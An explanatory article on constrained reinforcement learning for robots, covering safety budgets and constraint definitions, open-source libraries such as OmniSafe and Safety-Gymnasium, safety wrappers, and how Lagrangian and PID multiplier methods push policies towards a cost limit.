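# Safety wrappers and constrained reinforcement learning libraries: what they enforce, what they log and how they hold up on physical systems

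## What is a safety budget in reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning trains software, called an agent, to make decisions by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number that scores the result, and adjusts its behaviour to score higher. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a second number, the cost, which scores harm, and limits how much cost the agent may accumulate. That limit is the safety budget. Open-source libraries such as OmniSafe supply algorithms that train an agent against a budget, and collections such as Safety-Gymnasium supply simulated tasks to train it on. At the end of a run, the log usually includes an average cost to compare with the budget. Whether an average below the budget helps an engineer predict how a physical machine will behave depends first on what that average measures.

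In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei describe a simulated robot named Point on a flat floor scattered with circular hazard areas. Point has one control for turning and one for driving forwards or backwards. Its task is to reach a goal, which the simulator moves each time the robot arrives. At each time step, the agent reads its sensors and picks an action, in this case how to turn and drive. Its policy is the rule that maps sensor readings to actions, in practice a neural network whose weights change during training. The environment returns a reward for moving towards the goal and for reaching it. An episode is one run from a fresh start to a stopping point. The simulator rearranges the floor before each episode, so memorising a route does not help.

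A new policy is close to random. To find out what earns reward, the agent has to explore, which means trying actions whose results it cannot predict. Some of these actions go badly. OpenAI's post announcing the *Safety Gym* environments (2019) gives the example of a factory robot arm that flails at the start of training and could hit someone working nearby.

### Reward, cost and the constrained problem

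In the basic set-up, the environment returns a cost of one for every step the robot spends doing something unsafe, such as standing in a hazard circle, and zero otherwise. The circles are not solid, so the robot can drive through them. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a faster successor to such benchmarks, plots how two agents behaved in its version of the task. In one episode, an agent trained on reward alone cut straight through the hazards and reached 33 goals. An agent trained with a cost limit drove around most of the hazards and still reached 31.

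Researchers usually write the problem down as a constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. "Markov" means that what happens next depends on the present state and action and not on the earlier history. The CMDP lists the possible states and actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, a reward r, a cost c and a budget d, and asks for the policy that solves:

maximise E[Σ rₜ] subject to E[Σ cₜ] ≤ d

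The sums run over the steps t of an episode, and E is the average over all the episodes the policy might produce, given the random layouts and any randomness in the policy itself. The name "safety budget" for d comes from *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022), which treats it as something an agent uses up during an episode. A common budget is 25 for an episode of 1,000 steps, so the robot can spend an average of 2.5% of its time in hazards and still count as safe.

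The budget covers only what the cost function scores. The easier constrained version of the Point robot's task has a fragile vase on the floor, but the environment assigns no cost to hitting it. The robot may therefore have knocked the vase over in a run with a logged cost of zero. Ray and colleagues acknowledge the general problem that a badly designed cost function produces an unsafe agent, just as a badly designed reward does. They respond that cost functions can also be learned from human data, and they conjecture that a cost such as "do not strike a human" should carry over between tasks better than a reward would.

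Many versions of the CMDP also contain a discount factor γ, a number between zero and one, and multiply rewards and costs at step t by γᵗ. This keeps the sums finite when a task has no natural end, and it gives near consequences more weight than distant ones. With γ at 0.99, a cost of 1 counts as 0.37 at step 100 and as less than 0.01 at step 500. A robot that stays clear of hazards for 500 steps and then parks in one for the remaining 500 has an undiscounted cost of 500 but a discounted cost of about 0.65. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, note that the implementations they tested train on discounted estimates, while the evaluation adds up the undiscounted costs.

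### Three meanings of "within budget"

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes seven ways to write a safety constraint. Three of them cover most of what people mean when they say an agent stayed within its limits. Suppose the robot runs ten episodes, nine with a cost of 10 each and one with a cost of 150. The total cost is 240, and the average is 24 per episode.

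| Constraint | Condition (discount left out) | The ten episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Expected | E[Σ cₜ] ≤ 25 | Met, with an average of 24 |
| Per-episode | Σ cₜ ≤ 25 with probability one | Broken in one episode |
| Per-step ("never touch a hazard") | cₜ = 0 at every step, with probability one | Broken in all ten episodes |

The same ten runs of a robot can count as safe, occasionally unsafe or always unsafe, depending on how the budget is defined. A per-episode budget is stricter than an average budget, because a policy that never exceeds 25 in any episode cannot average more than 25, while one that averages 25 can still exceed it in some episodes. Sootla and colleagues argue for the stricter version with the example of landing an aircraft, where a 0.99 probability of success may not be good enough.

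An expected budget limits the worst episodes only loosely. Because cost is never negative, an average of 25 means that at most one episode in six can cost 150 or more. However, a robot also meets this budget if it incurs no cost in 39 episodes and spends all 1,000 steps of the fortieth inside a hazard. Tetteh and Fleming propose reporting the average of the worst tenth of episodes alongside the mean, which for the ten episodes above would be 150. When they ran five standard algorithms on a version of the Point robot's task, only Constrained Policy Optimization stayed under the budget of 25. Its mean cost was 19, but its worst tenth of episodes averaged 139. It also earned a reward of only 2.9, against roughly 25 for the best of the others, so the robot that met the budget was not useful.

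Ten episodes are a small sample. If one more of the nine low-cost episodes had had a cost of 150, the average would have been 38, which is over the expected budget. The per-episode constraint is even harder to verify by running the robot. If one episode in ten exceeds the budget, ten in a row will still stay within it about 35% of the time, and no finite number of episodes within budget can show that the probability of exceeding it is zero. Showing that requires an argument about how the system works.

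Most published results concern the expected constraint. Tomilin and colleagues call it the most widely adopted constraint in the field and use it themselves. They count a policy as safe when its average cost over 128 evaluation episodes is below 25. Unless a results table gives another definition, "safe" in this literature is best read as meaning that the average cost stayed within a limit.

### Safety during training and safety afterwards

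A safety budget can apply to the finished policy or to the agent's behavior during training. Satisfying the constraint while still learning is called safe exploration. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses a strict form, in which the constraint must hold with probability one throughout training. Ray and colleagues use a less strict measure, the total cost of a training run divided by its total number of steps. This rate multiplied by the average episode length is at or below the budget d exactly when the average training episode was within budget. They acknowledge that the measure does not distinguish a steady run from one that alternates between very safe and very unsafe behavior.

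A robot can fall often during training even if its finished policy never falls. In *STRIDE*, Bohlinger and Peters (2026) taught two simulated humanoid robots to walk from scratch. Each learned from only 12 to 14 minutes of experience and fell about 440 times, or roughly once every two seconds, with 99% of the falls coming before it could walk. The finished policies completed every episode, so an evaluation of those policies alone would record no falls.

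In a simulator, the 440 falls only use some computing time, because the program stands the robot up undamaged and starts the next episode. Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026), in *SafeExplorer*, point out that a fall on real hardware can break the robot and that a reset can't undo the damage. They therefore judge a training method by the number of falls as well as the final reward.

Even gentle failures add up on a physical machine. In *The Open Ant*, Lupu, Spieler and colleagues (2026) built a four-legged robot to survive learning, with oversized motors and joint limits that prevent it from hitting itself. It learned to walk in about an hour. Along the way it wore holes in its feet, which the team covered with printed rubbery socks, and a leg broke during one run and took ten minutes to repair. The team also cut the opening phase of random actions from 5,000 steps to 2,000, partly to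 reduce the risk of damaging the robot. Walking ground fine dust off the wooden floor, which gradually changed the friction under the feet. By the fifth hour of such a run, the robot and floor are slightly different from those on which a safety cost was measured in the first hour.

### Where a tool can act

Software for keeping an agent within budget can be part of the learning algorithm or wrap the environment. In the algorithm, it changes how training updates the policy, usually with a Lagrange multiplier, a weight on cost that rises while the agent is over budget and falls while it is under. Only the policy remains after training, so unless other code monitors the machine, nothing intervenes when the policy steers it toward a hazard.

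The alternative is a safety wrapper, a layer of code between the policy and the environment. Every action passes through it to the environment, and every observation, reward and cost passes back through it. The wrapper can keep a running count of cost, end the episode when the budget is used up, or replace an action before it reaches the motors. Engineers call a wrapper that replaces actions a safety filter. The learning algorithm stays the same. Sootla and colleagues built their method as a wrapper, and it works with several algorithms because it modifies the environment rather than the algorithm. Unlike a training rule, a wrapper can also stay in place after training.

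Even when the algorithm's code is unchanged, a safety mechanism can change the data it learns from. When a recovery controller takes over from the policy, as in the work of Daneshmand and colleagues, the recorded experience mixes the behaviour of two controllers. Common training methods assume that the policy alone produced this experience, so their updates become biased. If the recovery controller kept the robot upright during training, the training record shows how the policy and the recovery controller perform together. Daneshmand and colleagues therefore treat the recovery controller as still active when the trained policy is in use.

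All of this relies on one function call. In Safety-Gymnasium a program advances the simulation by one step with this line:

```
obs, reward, cost, terminated, truncated, info = env.step(action)
```

Safety-Gymnasium returns cost as a separate value alongside reward, whereas the older Safety Gym put it in the `info` dictionary, which ordinary learning algorithms don't use. Neither includes a budget, because Ray and colleagues deliberately left the choice of constraint and threshold to the algorithm and its user. Someone therefore has to write code that adds up the costs and compares the total with the budget d, and small mistakes in that code change the result. The sample loop in Safety-Gymnasium's *Basic Usage* sets the episode cost to zero before the loop starts but doesn't reset it when a new episode begins. A user who copied it into a longer run would log a total that spans several episodes.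 The total also depends on how cost is defined. Safety Gym can report either the sum of all costs at a step or only whether any cost occurred, so a robot that touches two forbidden objects at once may incur a cost of two or one.

### Why not subtract the cost from the reward?

A simpler method is to pick a fixed weight w and train on r − w·c with any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. OpenAI illustrates the problem with this method using the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the pay is high enough, reckless driving is profitable, and the designer learns this only after training. With a constraint, the designer chooses an acceptable collision rate, and training adjusts the fine until the car meets it. Ray and colleagues add that a fixed weight ignores safety during training. This objection is weaker because, as they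 acknowledge, a CMDP alone does not provide a way to explore safely either.

Sometimes no penalty weight gives the best solution within the limit. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025), a paper on deep learning in general, gives a small example. The task is to minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin x at or below a limit, say 0.5. The answer is x = π/6. Suppose we minimise cos x + w·sin x instead. For any w below 1, the minimum is at π/2, where sin x is 1, well above the limit. For any w above 1, the minimum is at 0, where the limit is met but cos x has its worst possible value. At w = 1 the two ends tie, so no weight gives π/6.

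In practice, the problem is more often tuning the weight. Ramirez and colleagues trained a classifier that had to reach a target of 70% on one measure, and tried 20 fixed weights spread over six orders of magnitude. None hit the target. A weight that adjusted itself during training hit it at 15 of 20 adjustment speeds. They admit that a finer search might well have found a fixed weight that worked. They also argue that budgets make accountability easier, because raising a budget visibly changes the requirement, while lowering a weight has the same effect but looks like routine tuning.

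Tomilin and colleagues compared a fixed weight with a Lagrange multiplier on eight simulated robot tasks. At the easiest level, both methods met the budget on seven tasks. At the two harder levels, the fixed weight met it on three and two tasks respectively, while the multiplier met it on all eight at both levels but earned little reward.

The tie at the easiest level is a fair argument for the fixed weight, which needs no extra components and cannot oscillate as an adjusting weight can. *OopsieVerse* (2026), a benchmark that simulates damage to household objects, used a weighted damage penalty to train robot arms from scratch and reports safe completion of over 80% of tasks, compared with almost none in the comparison run. Ramirez and colleagues, who argue for constraints, accept that a penalty is the more natural choice for a mild preference with no obvious threshold. For example, a designer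 may want a robot to drive smoothly but have no basis for setting a budget because they cannot say how much jerkiness is too much.

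## Which libraries and test environments exist, and what does each provide?

In 2019, OpenAI released Safety Gym, a set of tasks that return a cost, and the safety starter agents, a companion package of algorithms that train against a limit on that cost. An engineer who prefers a budget to a fixed penalty needs both kinds of tool. Several later tools build on these two packages or reuse the Safety Gym tasks.

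### From Safety Gym to Safety-Gymnasium

Safety Gym had three robots (Point, a two-wheeled Car and a four-legged Doggo) and three kinds of task (reaching a goal, pressing buttons and pushing a box). The starter agents implemented four standard algorithms in version 1 of TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library. *OmniSafe* (Ji, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) points out that OpenAI never updated the package and that TensorFlow 1 has been obsolete for years. Safety Gym itself relies on mujoco-py, a connector to the physics engine MuJoCo, and support for mujoco-py ended after 2021.

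*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), from a group at Peking University, rebuilt the tasks and connected them directly to MuJoCo. It added a racing car, a four-legged "ant", and tasks with several agents or with camera images as input. In another set of tasks, a simulated walker is rewarded for moving faster but must stay within a speed limit. The group also released SafePO, a library of 16 algorithms, each in its own file, and ran them on 54 environments.

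They also changed the physical parameters of the Point and Car robots because both oscillated too much. The Point robot in Safety-Gymnasium therefore differs slightly from the one in Safety Gym, so an average cost of 25 in one is not strictly comparable with 25 in the other.

Many ready-made wrappers expect the Gymnasium interface, which has no separate place for cost. Gymnasium is the maintained successor to OpenAI's Gym. Safety-Gymnasium's README, which Ecosyste.ms' *safety-gymnasium* reproduces, describes two converters that move the cost into the `info` dictionary and back, so that users can insert ordinary wrappers in between. Those wrappers can still lose costs. For example, if a wrapper repeats each action four times, adds up the rewards and passes on only the last `info` dictionary, three of the four costs are lost. According to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of safety-gymnasium*,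 version 0.1.1 fixed a related mistake in the library's own code, an automatic-reset wrapper that had no cost.

### Where the simulated cost comes from

A user who designs a new task in Safety-Gymnasium writes the reward function but not the cost function, because the environment computes the cost from the objects in the scene. A pillar produces cost when the robot touches it, and a boundary wall when the robot crosses it from the inside. For a hazard circle, the environment compares the robot's distance from the centre with the circle's radius, and the simulator holds both numbers exactly. In the speed tasks, the environment computes the cost from the robot's exact velocity.

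The policy does not receive this information. In Safety-Gymnasium's sample task, it observes 28 numbers: three each from a simulated accelerometer, speed sensor, gyroscope and magnetometer, and 16 from a simulated lidar that detects only the circle marked out for the task. The environment, however, scores the policy using the exact state of the simulation.

A physical robot has no component that returns a cost, so an engineer has to build one, for example from a ceiling camera that tracks the robot, a bumper switch that registers contact, or joint sensors used to estimate speed. OmniSafe accepts custom environments, so the engineer could connect such a detector to it, but would have to write the cost function and measure how often the detector is wrong.

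Errors in the logged cost also make the budget check inaccurate. Suppose the camera misses one in five of the steps that the robot spends in a hazard and never raises a false alarm. A logged average of 24 then means a true average of 30, which exceeds a budget of 25. Training doesn't correct this, because the algorithm uses only the logged cost. If training brings the logged average to exactly 25, the true average is about 31.

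### Inside OmniSafe

OmniSafe comes from the same university and concentrates on algorithms, with Safety-Gymnasium as its main source of tasks. Ji and colleagues describe its data flow as a cycle. With the Point robot, one turn of the cycle runs as follows:

1. The environment, usually in several parallel copies, returns observations, rewards and costs.
2. An environment wrapper restarts any copy whose episode has ended and can rescale the numbers.
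3. An adapter arranges the data in the form that the chosen problem requires.
4. The learner updates the policy network and two further networks, one that predicts future reward and one that predicts future cost.
5. An action wrapper converts the policy's output, for example a number between −1 and 1, into the range that the simulated motors accept.

Several processes can run this cycle at once. They regularly pool their gradients, the numbers that determine how training adjusts each weight, to keep their networks identical.

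In OmniSafe, "wrapper" has a narrower meaning than in "safety wrapper". The library's documentation lists wrappers that impose a time limit, restart episodes, and rescale observations, rewards, costs or actions. None of them compares an action with a safety limit, so if the policy commands full speed towards an obstacle, the action wrapper rescales the command and passes it on.

Users can change the problem without rewriting the algorithm by swapping the adapter. With the standard adapter, the learner trains on a CMDP with an expected constraint. The adapter for Sauté RL adds the unspent budget to the agent's observation, so the same learner trains on a problem with a per-episode constraint. Users make this swap by selecting `PPOSaute` instead of `PPOLag`. Both versions still receive their cost from the environment, so neither learns to avoid a fragile vase if that cost ignores it.

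OmniSafe's README, in the copy at Ecosyste.ms, lists 32 algorithms. Thirteen are on-policy and learn only from data the current policy has just produced. Six are off-policy and also reuse older data. Four are model-based and learn to predict what the environment will do, then plan with those predictions. Three are offline and learn from a fixed recording. The other six apply each of two standard algorithms to three rewritten versions of the problem: Sauté, its relative Simmer, and a version that ends the episode early. Twelve of the 19 on-policy and off-policy algorithms adjust a Lagrange multiplier.

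The README also lists Recovery RL, in which a second policy takes over near danger, but without the tick that marks a finished implementation. A user who wants a backup policy therefore has to add one.

### Per-step limits, drones and robot arms

*safe-control-gym* (Yuan, Hall and colleagues, 2021) requires limits to hold at every moment, as control engineers usually do. Each constraint has the form c(xᵢ, uᵢ) ≤ 0 for every step i of the episode, where x is the state of the machine and u is the input to its motors. A user can therefore limit a drone's height, its thrust or a combination of the two. The environments are a cart that balances a pole and a drone that moves in one or two dimensions, and the tasks are to hold a position or follow a path.

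The software also gives the controller the machine's equations of motion in symbolic form. For the one-dimensional drone, the equation is z̈ = T/m − g, or upward acceleration equals thrust divided by mass, minus gravity. Before sending a thrust command, the controller can use this equation to calculate whether the thrust will carry the drone past a height limit.

*safe-control-gym* can make a simulated machine deviate from its equations, as real machines do. It can vary the mass and starting position, add noise or sudden jolts to the commands and sensor readings, and apply an outside force such as wind. If the drone is only 10% heavier than the controller assumes, the thrust meant to keep it hovering lets it accelerate downwards at 0.89 metres per second squared, and it drops about 45 centimetres in the first second. Adding constraints and disturbances slows the drone simulation from 9.3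 to 7.6 times real time, according to Ecosyste.ms' *safe-control-gym*.

The package includes classical controllers and reinforcement learning for comparison, and safety filters that can replace an action while the machine is running. A simulated drone with known equations of motion suits these filters far better than Safety Gym's Point robot does, because Safety Gym supplies no such equations for a filter to use.

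Bullet-Safety-Gym (2022) is named after Bullet, the open-source physics engine that *safe-control-gym* also uses. In *GUARD*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2023) describe its robots as realistic but note that it offers only navigation tasks and four safe learning methods. They built GUARD on Safety Gym to offer more variety, with eight ready-made types of robot, including drones and arms, and tasks such as chasing and defending.

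GUARD has eight algorithms, one of which ignores cost and serves as a baseline. All eight use the same learning method and network size, so a difference in results is easier to trace to the safety component. Five of the others build the constraint into training. The remaining two correct the policy's action before the robot executes it. One moves it to the nearest action that a learned linear model predicts to be safe, and the other adjusts it step by step to lower a learned estimate of future cost. Both corrections depend on the accuracy of their learned models, which is low at the start of training.

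### Learning from recordings

An agent that learns offline, from recorded data, does not have to explore, so it causes no new harm during training. DSRL provides such datasets for constrained problems, and OSRL provides algorithms that learn from them. FSRL, from the same developers, instead trains agents online by trial and error.

DSRL's recordings come from simulated robots and vehicles and include a cost for every step. A company with logs from a real machine would have to assign a cost to each step before using the same algorithms. The trained policy can also reach situations that are not in the recordings, where no data supports its cost estimates.

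### What SafeRL-Lite does at the limit

Mishra, Phung and colleagues (2025), in *SafeRL-Lite*, offer a small library for what they call hard safety constraints. Its wrapper fits around an ordinary environment with a short list of possible actions. At each step, it evaluates every constraint Cᵢ(s, a) ≤ 0 for the present state s and the proposed action a. If all of them hold, the action goes through. Otherwise the wrapper substitutes the action a′ that minimises

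Σᵢ max(0, Cᵢ(s, a′))

which is the total amount by which the limits are exceeded. The wrapper can also subtract a penalty from the reward or end the episode.

When every available action breaks a constraint, this rule selects the least bad one, so the violation still happens. The rule also reacts late. Mishra and colleagues tested it on CartPole, where the agent pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole, and limited the cart's speed to 0.5. The rule checks the cart's current speed, which is part of the state and is the same for both pushes. At a speed of 0.45, both pushes satisfy the constraint, so the wrapper lets through a push that takes the cart over the limit. At 0.6, both exceed the limit by the same 0.1, so the formula doesn't favor the push that slows the cart. To prevent the violation, a wrapper would have to predict the speed after each push, which the published rule does not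 do.

The agent often broke the limit early in training, but violations declined until it consistently chose safe actions by about episode 150 of 200. This gradual decline is what one would expect from an agent learning to avoid a penalty. A wrapper that enforced the limit would have prevented violations from the first episode. Mishra and colleagues credit the penalty and the enforcement together, and their single experiment does not separate the effects of the two.

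### The tools side by side

The table also includes two newer benchmarks, CRAX and SafeOR-Gym. The earlier example of the hazard-avoiding agent came from CRAX, and SafeOR-Gym provides industrial planning problems. "Expected" and "per-step" mean the same as in the previous section.

| Tool | Year | What it supplies | Kind of constraint | Can it change unsafe actions at run time? | Latest release, or paper |
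|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Gym and starter agents | 2019 | Navigation tasks, four algorithms | Expected in the agents; the tasks set none | No | Archived |
| Safety-Gymnasium and SafePO | 2023 | Navigation, speed, camera and multi-agent tasks, 16 algorithms | Expected | No | 1.2.1, August 2023; SafePO has no numbered release |
| OmniSafe | 2024 | 32 algorithms and training tools | Mostly expected; per-episode with Sauté | No | 0.5.0, May 2024, then a beta |
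| safe-control-gym | 2021 | Cart-pole and drone tasks, controllers, safety filters | Per-step | Yes, with a filter | 1.0.0, over a year old in May 2026 |
| Bullet-Safety-Gym | 2022 | Navigation tasks, four algorithms | Expected | No | Undated update for Gymnasium |
| GUARD | 2023 | Tasks for eight robot types, eight algorithms | Mostly expected | Yes, in two algorithms | Paper, 2023 |
| FSRL, OSRL, DSRL | 2023 | Online algorithms, offline algorithms, recorded data | Expected | No | DSRL 0.1.0 |
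| SafeRL-Lite | 2025 | Constraint wrapper, one learning agent, tools that explain decisions | Per-step in intent | Yes, by the rule above | Paper, 2025 |
| SafeOR-Gym | 2025 | Planning and scheduling tasks | Expected | Supplies tasks only | Paper, 2025 |
| CRAX | 2026 | Fast simulated robot tasks | Expected | No | Paper, 2026 |

### Maintenance in 2026

Most of this software has changed little since 2024. OpenAI has archived both of its packages, and SourcePulse's *safety-gym by openai* and *safety-starter-agents by openai* indicate that no updates are expected. SafePO's code last changed in March 2024, according to a May 2025 Ecosyste.ms record.

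The latest version of Safety-Gymnasium is 1.2.1, which Safety CLI's *Safety-gymnasium* dates to 24 August 2023. A copy of the developers' GitHub page, under the name PKU-Alignment, shows that the repository was updated in December 2025, so someone is still working on it. According to the README, versions 1.1.0 and 1.2.0 were too large for PyPI, the standard source of Python packages, and users should download the code manually. Two people who have both installed Safety-Gymnasium may therefore have different tasks, which can make results hard to reproduce.

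OmniSafe's last full release, 0.5.0, dates from 4 May 2024, according to Safety CLI. SourcePulse's *omnisafe by PKU-Alignment* dates the last code change to about a year before May 2026. People still use the library, with pepy.tech's *omnisafe* listing 1,239 downloads in 30 days, although automated test systems account for some of these. Of the older tools, *safe-control-gym* shows the most sustained work. Its developers were still changing the code in May 2025, according to Ecosyste.ms, whose *Recent Releases of safe-control-gym* lists 1.0.0 as the newest version. The newer *MASA-Safe-RL*, listed on PyPI, adds constraints on the probability of harm and on the order of events, but its developers describe it as at a very early stage.

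A lack of updates helps a benchmark, because a result from 2023 remains comparable with a new one, but it is a drawback on a working machine. OmniSafe's developers test it on Python 3.8 to 3.10, and Python's maintainers scheduled security fixes for 3.10, the newest of these, to end in October 2026. After that, anyone who runs OmniSafe on a robot's computer has to choose between an unsupported version of Python and one on which the developers have not tested the library.

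### Built for research

All of the tools in the table are research software, as the papers on the main ones make clear. Ji and colleagues built OmniSafe to speed up research and checked its algorithms by reproducing published results in two sets of simulated tasks. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that tests on real robots matter, but chose simulation so that more researchers could take part. Ji and colleagues expect training to move from simulators to the real world, where safety matters far more, and offer Safety-Gymnasium for comparing algorithms before then.

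OmniSafe's promotional *Features* page describes its aim as "true safety in a real sense", next to videos of simulated Point and Car robots. The page also reports that automated tests cover 97% of the code. These tests can catch programming errors but do not measure how a trained policy behaves. Zhao and colleagues write that GUARD's eight kinds of constraint comprehensively cover the safety requirements of real-world applications. They classify the constraints by whether the robot can pass through an obstacle, whether the obstacle moves, and in how many dimensions. None of the constraints covers wear on the robot itself, such as the holes that developed in the Open Ant's feet.

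Only SafeRL-Lite comes close to claiming that it is fit for use on physical systems. Its developers write about runtime safety guarantees and about safety-critical applications that deploy agents trained without constraints. Their evidence is the CartPole experiment, in which the agent exceeded its speed limit while the wrapper was active.

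## How do constrained algorithms push a policy towards its budget?

Most of OmniSafe's on-policy and off-policy algorithms control cost with a Lagrange multiplier, which acts as an adjustable penalty. Others limit the size of each update, add a fixed penalty, or switch between earning reward and cutting cost. All of them change the policy network's weights after a batch of experience, so they correct behaviour only after it has occurred.

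### From a limit to a price

Let R(π) be the average total reward of a policy π, and C(π) its average total cost. The Lagrangian method combines the two in one expression:

L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ(C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0

For a fixed policy, the minimum of L over λ depends on whether the policy is within budget. If the policy is over budget, C(π) − d is positive, so raising λ lowers L without limit. If it is within budget, the minimum is R(π), reached at λ = 0, or at any λ if the policy is exactly on budget. The policy whose minimum L is highest is therefore the one with the highest reward among those within budget, which is the solution of the constrained problem.

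Training algorithms solve the problem in the opposite order, as

min over λ ≥ 0 of max over π of L(π, λ)

because finding a good policy for a given λ is ordinary reinforcement learning. The order can matter. In the earlier example with cos x, no weight gave the right answer. In *CRPO*, Xu, Lang and Lan (2020) cite a proof that under certain assumptions the two orders reach the same value in constrained reinforcement learning. Randomness makes the difference, since an agent can mix two behaviours. If one costs 0 per episode and the other 50, an even mix averages exactly 25, which meets an expected budget of 25.

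To improve the policy, the algorithm estimates the advantage of each action it tried. The reward advantage Aʳ is the extra reward the agent can expect from taking that action in that state and then acting as usual. The cost advantage Aᶜ is the extra cost. The Lagrangian method trains on the combination

Aʳ − λAᶜ

and makes an action more likely if the result is positive. Suppose that a shortcut across the edge of a hazard gains the Point robot 1 extra unit of reward and 2 extra units of cost. At λ = 0.35 the shortcut scores 1 − 0.7 = 0.3, and training encourages it. At λ = 0.6 it scores −0.2, and training discourages it.

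The budget d does not appear in this combination because it is a constant and does not affect which actions score well. It influences the policy only through λ.

### Why the cost overshoots

After each batch of episodes, the algorithm compares the measured average cost with the budget and updates the multiplier:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(measured cost − d))

The step size η sets how fast λ changes. Suppose d is 25, η is 0.01, λ starts at 0, and four batches in a row have average costs of 60, 50, 30 and 20.

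| Batch | Measured cost | Change in λ | λ afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | +0.35 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 50 | +0.25 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 30 | +0.05 | 0.65 |
| 4 | 20 | −0.05 | 0.60 |

After a batch at more than twice the budget, λ is only 0.35, which is too low to stop training from encouraging the shortcut. By the fourth batch the policy is under budget, but λ is 0.60, close to its peak, so training continues to discourage the shortcut and the cost falls further below the budget than it needs to. After three more batches at a cost of 20, λ is down to 0.45 and training encourages the shortcut again. The cost starts to climb, but λ cannot rise until the average cost passes 25, and the cycle then repeats.

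*SGPC* (Liu, Zhang and Cong, 2026) gives the same explanation for the repeated violations it reports near the limit. Once the policy is within budget, the multiplier λ falls, reward dominates the updates, and the policy drifts back over it. λ stops changing only when the measured cost equals the budget or λ has reached zero. If the budget restricts the agent at all, the method therefore pushes the average cost towards 25, with no margin below it.

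*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) recognised this as a familiar problem in control engineering. The multiplier is a running total of past excesses, so it behaves like an integral controller. A heater that sets its power by adding up past temperature shortfalls has the same flaw, because its power is highest when the room reaches the target. In one of the paper's runs with the four-legged Doggo robot, cost and multiplier both oscillated throughout training, with the multiplier a quarter of a cycle behind.

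They also explain the oscillation with an older analysis of a simplified problem, in which the constraint is an equality and training is continuous. If x stands for the network's weights and g(x) for the excess cost, the weights follow

ẍ + Aẋ + αg(x)∇g = 0

This is the equation of a weight on a spring. The last term pulls the policy back towards the limit, more strongly when the multiplier's learning rate α is high. The middle term acts as friction, and its strength A depends on the curvature of the reward and cost functions, which the engineer doesn't choose. If A is too small, the policy swings back and forth past the limit.

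A larger η shortens the delay. On a Doggo task, an η of 0.1 removed the swings in cost, but the multiplier λ jumped between extremes from one update to the next, and the robot earned less reward. The standard convergence proofs favour a smaller η because they require λ to change more slowly than the policy. Stooke and colleagues point out that many policies may then exceed the limit before the penalty takes full effect.

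Measurement noise adds to the problem. By default, OmniSafe's *On-Policy Algorithms* benchmark collects 20,000 steps per update, or 20 episodes of 1,000 steps. Suppose nine in ten of a policy's episodes cost 10 and the tenth costs 150, as in the earlier example with an average of 24. The average of 20 such episodes typically differs from 24 by about 9, which moves λ up or down at random by about 0.09. That is more than the change in either of the last two rows of the table, even though the policy has not changed.

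### Adding proportional and derivative control

Stooke and colleagues replace the running total with a PID controller, a standard device in industry whose initials stand for proportional, integral and derivative. At each update it computes

λ = max(0, K_P·Δ + K_I·I + K_D·∂)

Δ is the current excess, measured cost minus d. I is the running total of past excesses, which cannot fall below zero. ∂ is the rise in cost since the last batch, or zero if the cost fell. The three K values are gains that the engineer chooses. Setting K_P and K_D to zero gives the ordinary Lagrangian update.

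With K_I and K_P both at 0.01 and K_D at zero, the same four batches give these multipliers:

| Measured cost | λ, integral only | λ, integral and proportional |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| 50 | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| 30 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| 20 | 0.60 | 0.55 |

The proportional term, which adds friction in the spring equation, doubles the multiplier's first response, so training discourages the shortcut after one batch instead of two. The multiplier also peaks a batch earlier and falls faster once the policy is under budget.

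The derivative term can act before the policy exceeds its budget. Suppose the running total is zero and the cost rises from 10 to 20, which is still within the budget of 25. The ordinary multiplier stays at zero. With K_P and K_D both at 0.01, the proportional term contributes −0.05 and the derivative term +0.10, so λ is 0.05. Because noise can also look like a rising cost, Stooke and colleagues smooth both terms.

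Proportional control reduced the total excess cost over the whole of training on all four Safety Gym tasks tested, across a wide range of values for the integral gain K_I. Adding the derivative term removed the overshoot that the ordinary method produced on a Doggo task.

They also address two problems of scale. First, a large λ makes the whole update large, which can destabilise training, so they divide the combined objective by 1 + λ. At λ = 9, reward then has a weight of 0.1 and cost a weight of 0.9. Second, multiplying every reward by ten requires a λ ten times as large, so gains tuned for the old rewards are too low. They therefore rescale the cost part of the update to the same size as the reward part. On a Point task, training was then almost identical with rewards at 0.1, 1 and 10 times their normal size.

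OmniSafe's results support PID control less strongly. On the easier constrained Point task, the ordinary multiplier and the PID version both ended with an average cost of about 26, against a limit of 25, when used with PPO, a common learning algorithm that keeps each policy change small. The PID version had a much smaller spread (8 versus 35) but also earned less reward (8.4 versus 13.0). With TRPO, a related algorithm, the two versions had almost the same cost and reward.

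### The 2026 successors

PID control has three gains to tune, and gains that work on one task may fail on another. In *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use active disturbance rejection control, another technique from control engineering. They treat everything that moves the cost, apart from the multiplier, as a single disturbance. A small calculation called an observer estimates this disturbance from the measured costs, and the multiplier compensates for it.

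The method also replaces the fixed budget with a temporary one that starts at the agent's current cost and tightens smoothly towards d. Suppose the cost starts at 60 and is not yet changing, and the tightening rate is 0.5 per update. The temporary budget is then about 51 after two updates, 39 after four and 28 after eight. An agent with a cost of 50 after two updates is at twice its real budget of 25, but just inside the temporary one. The method allows some early violations of the real budget to avoid an abrupt correction and the overshoot that follows.

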